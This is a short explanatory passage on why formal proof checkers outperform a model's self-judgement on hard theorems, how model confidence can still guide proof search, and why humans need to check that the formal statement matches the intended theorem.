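A proof checker's advantage over a model's own judgement is greatest on hard problems. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a theorem are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of faulty ones would be fairly good by the standards of self-assessment, yet only 3% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. A proof checker accepts no faulty proofs, so the program can keep generating attempts until one passes. With 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 95%.

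Self-assessment can still reduce the computation this search takes. A checker's verdict on a finished proof doesn't show which of ten unfinished approaches deserves more work. A program can use the model's own scores to decide which approaches to pursue first, and the model's confidence can help it decide which to abandon. The scores don't have to be very accurate. Overrating an approach wastes some computation and underrating one may mean discarding a good approach, but neither error can make the checker accept a false proof.

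A proof checker also can't verify that the formal theorem is the intended one. If the translation into formal language leaves out a condition, or adds one that makes the problem trivial, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A model can compare the formal statement with the original and may notice the difference, but it is less likely to if it wrote the translation. A mathematician should therefore read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.
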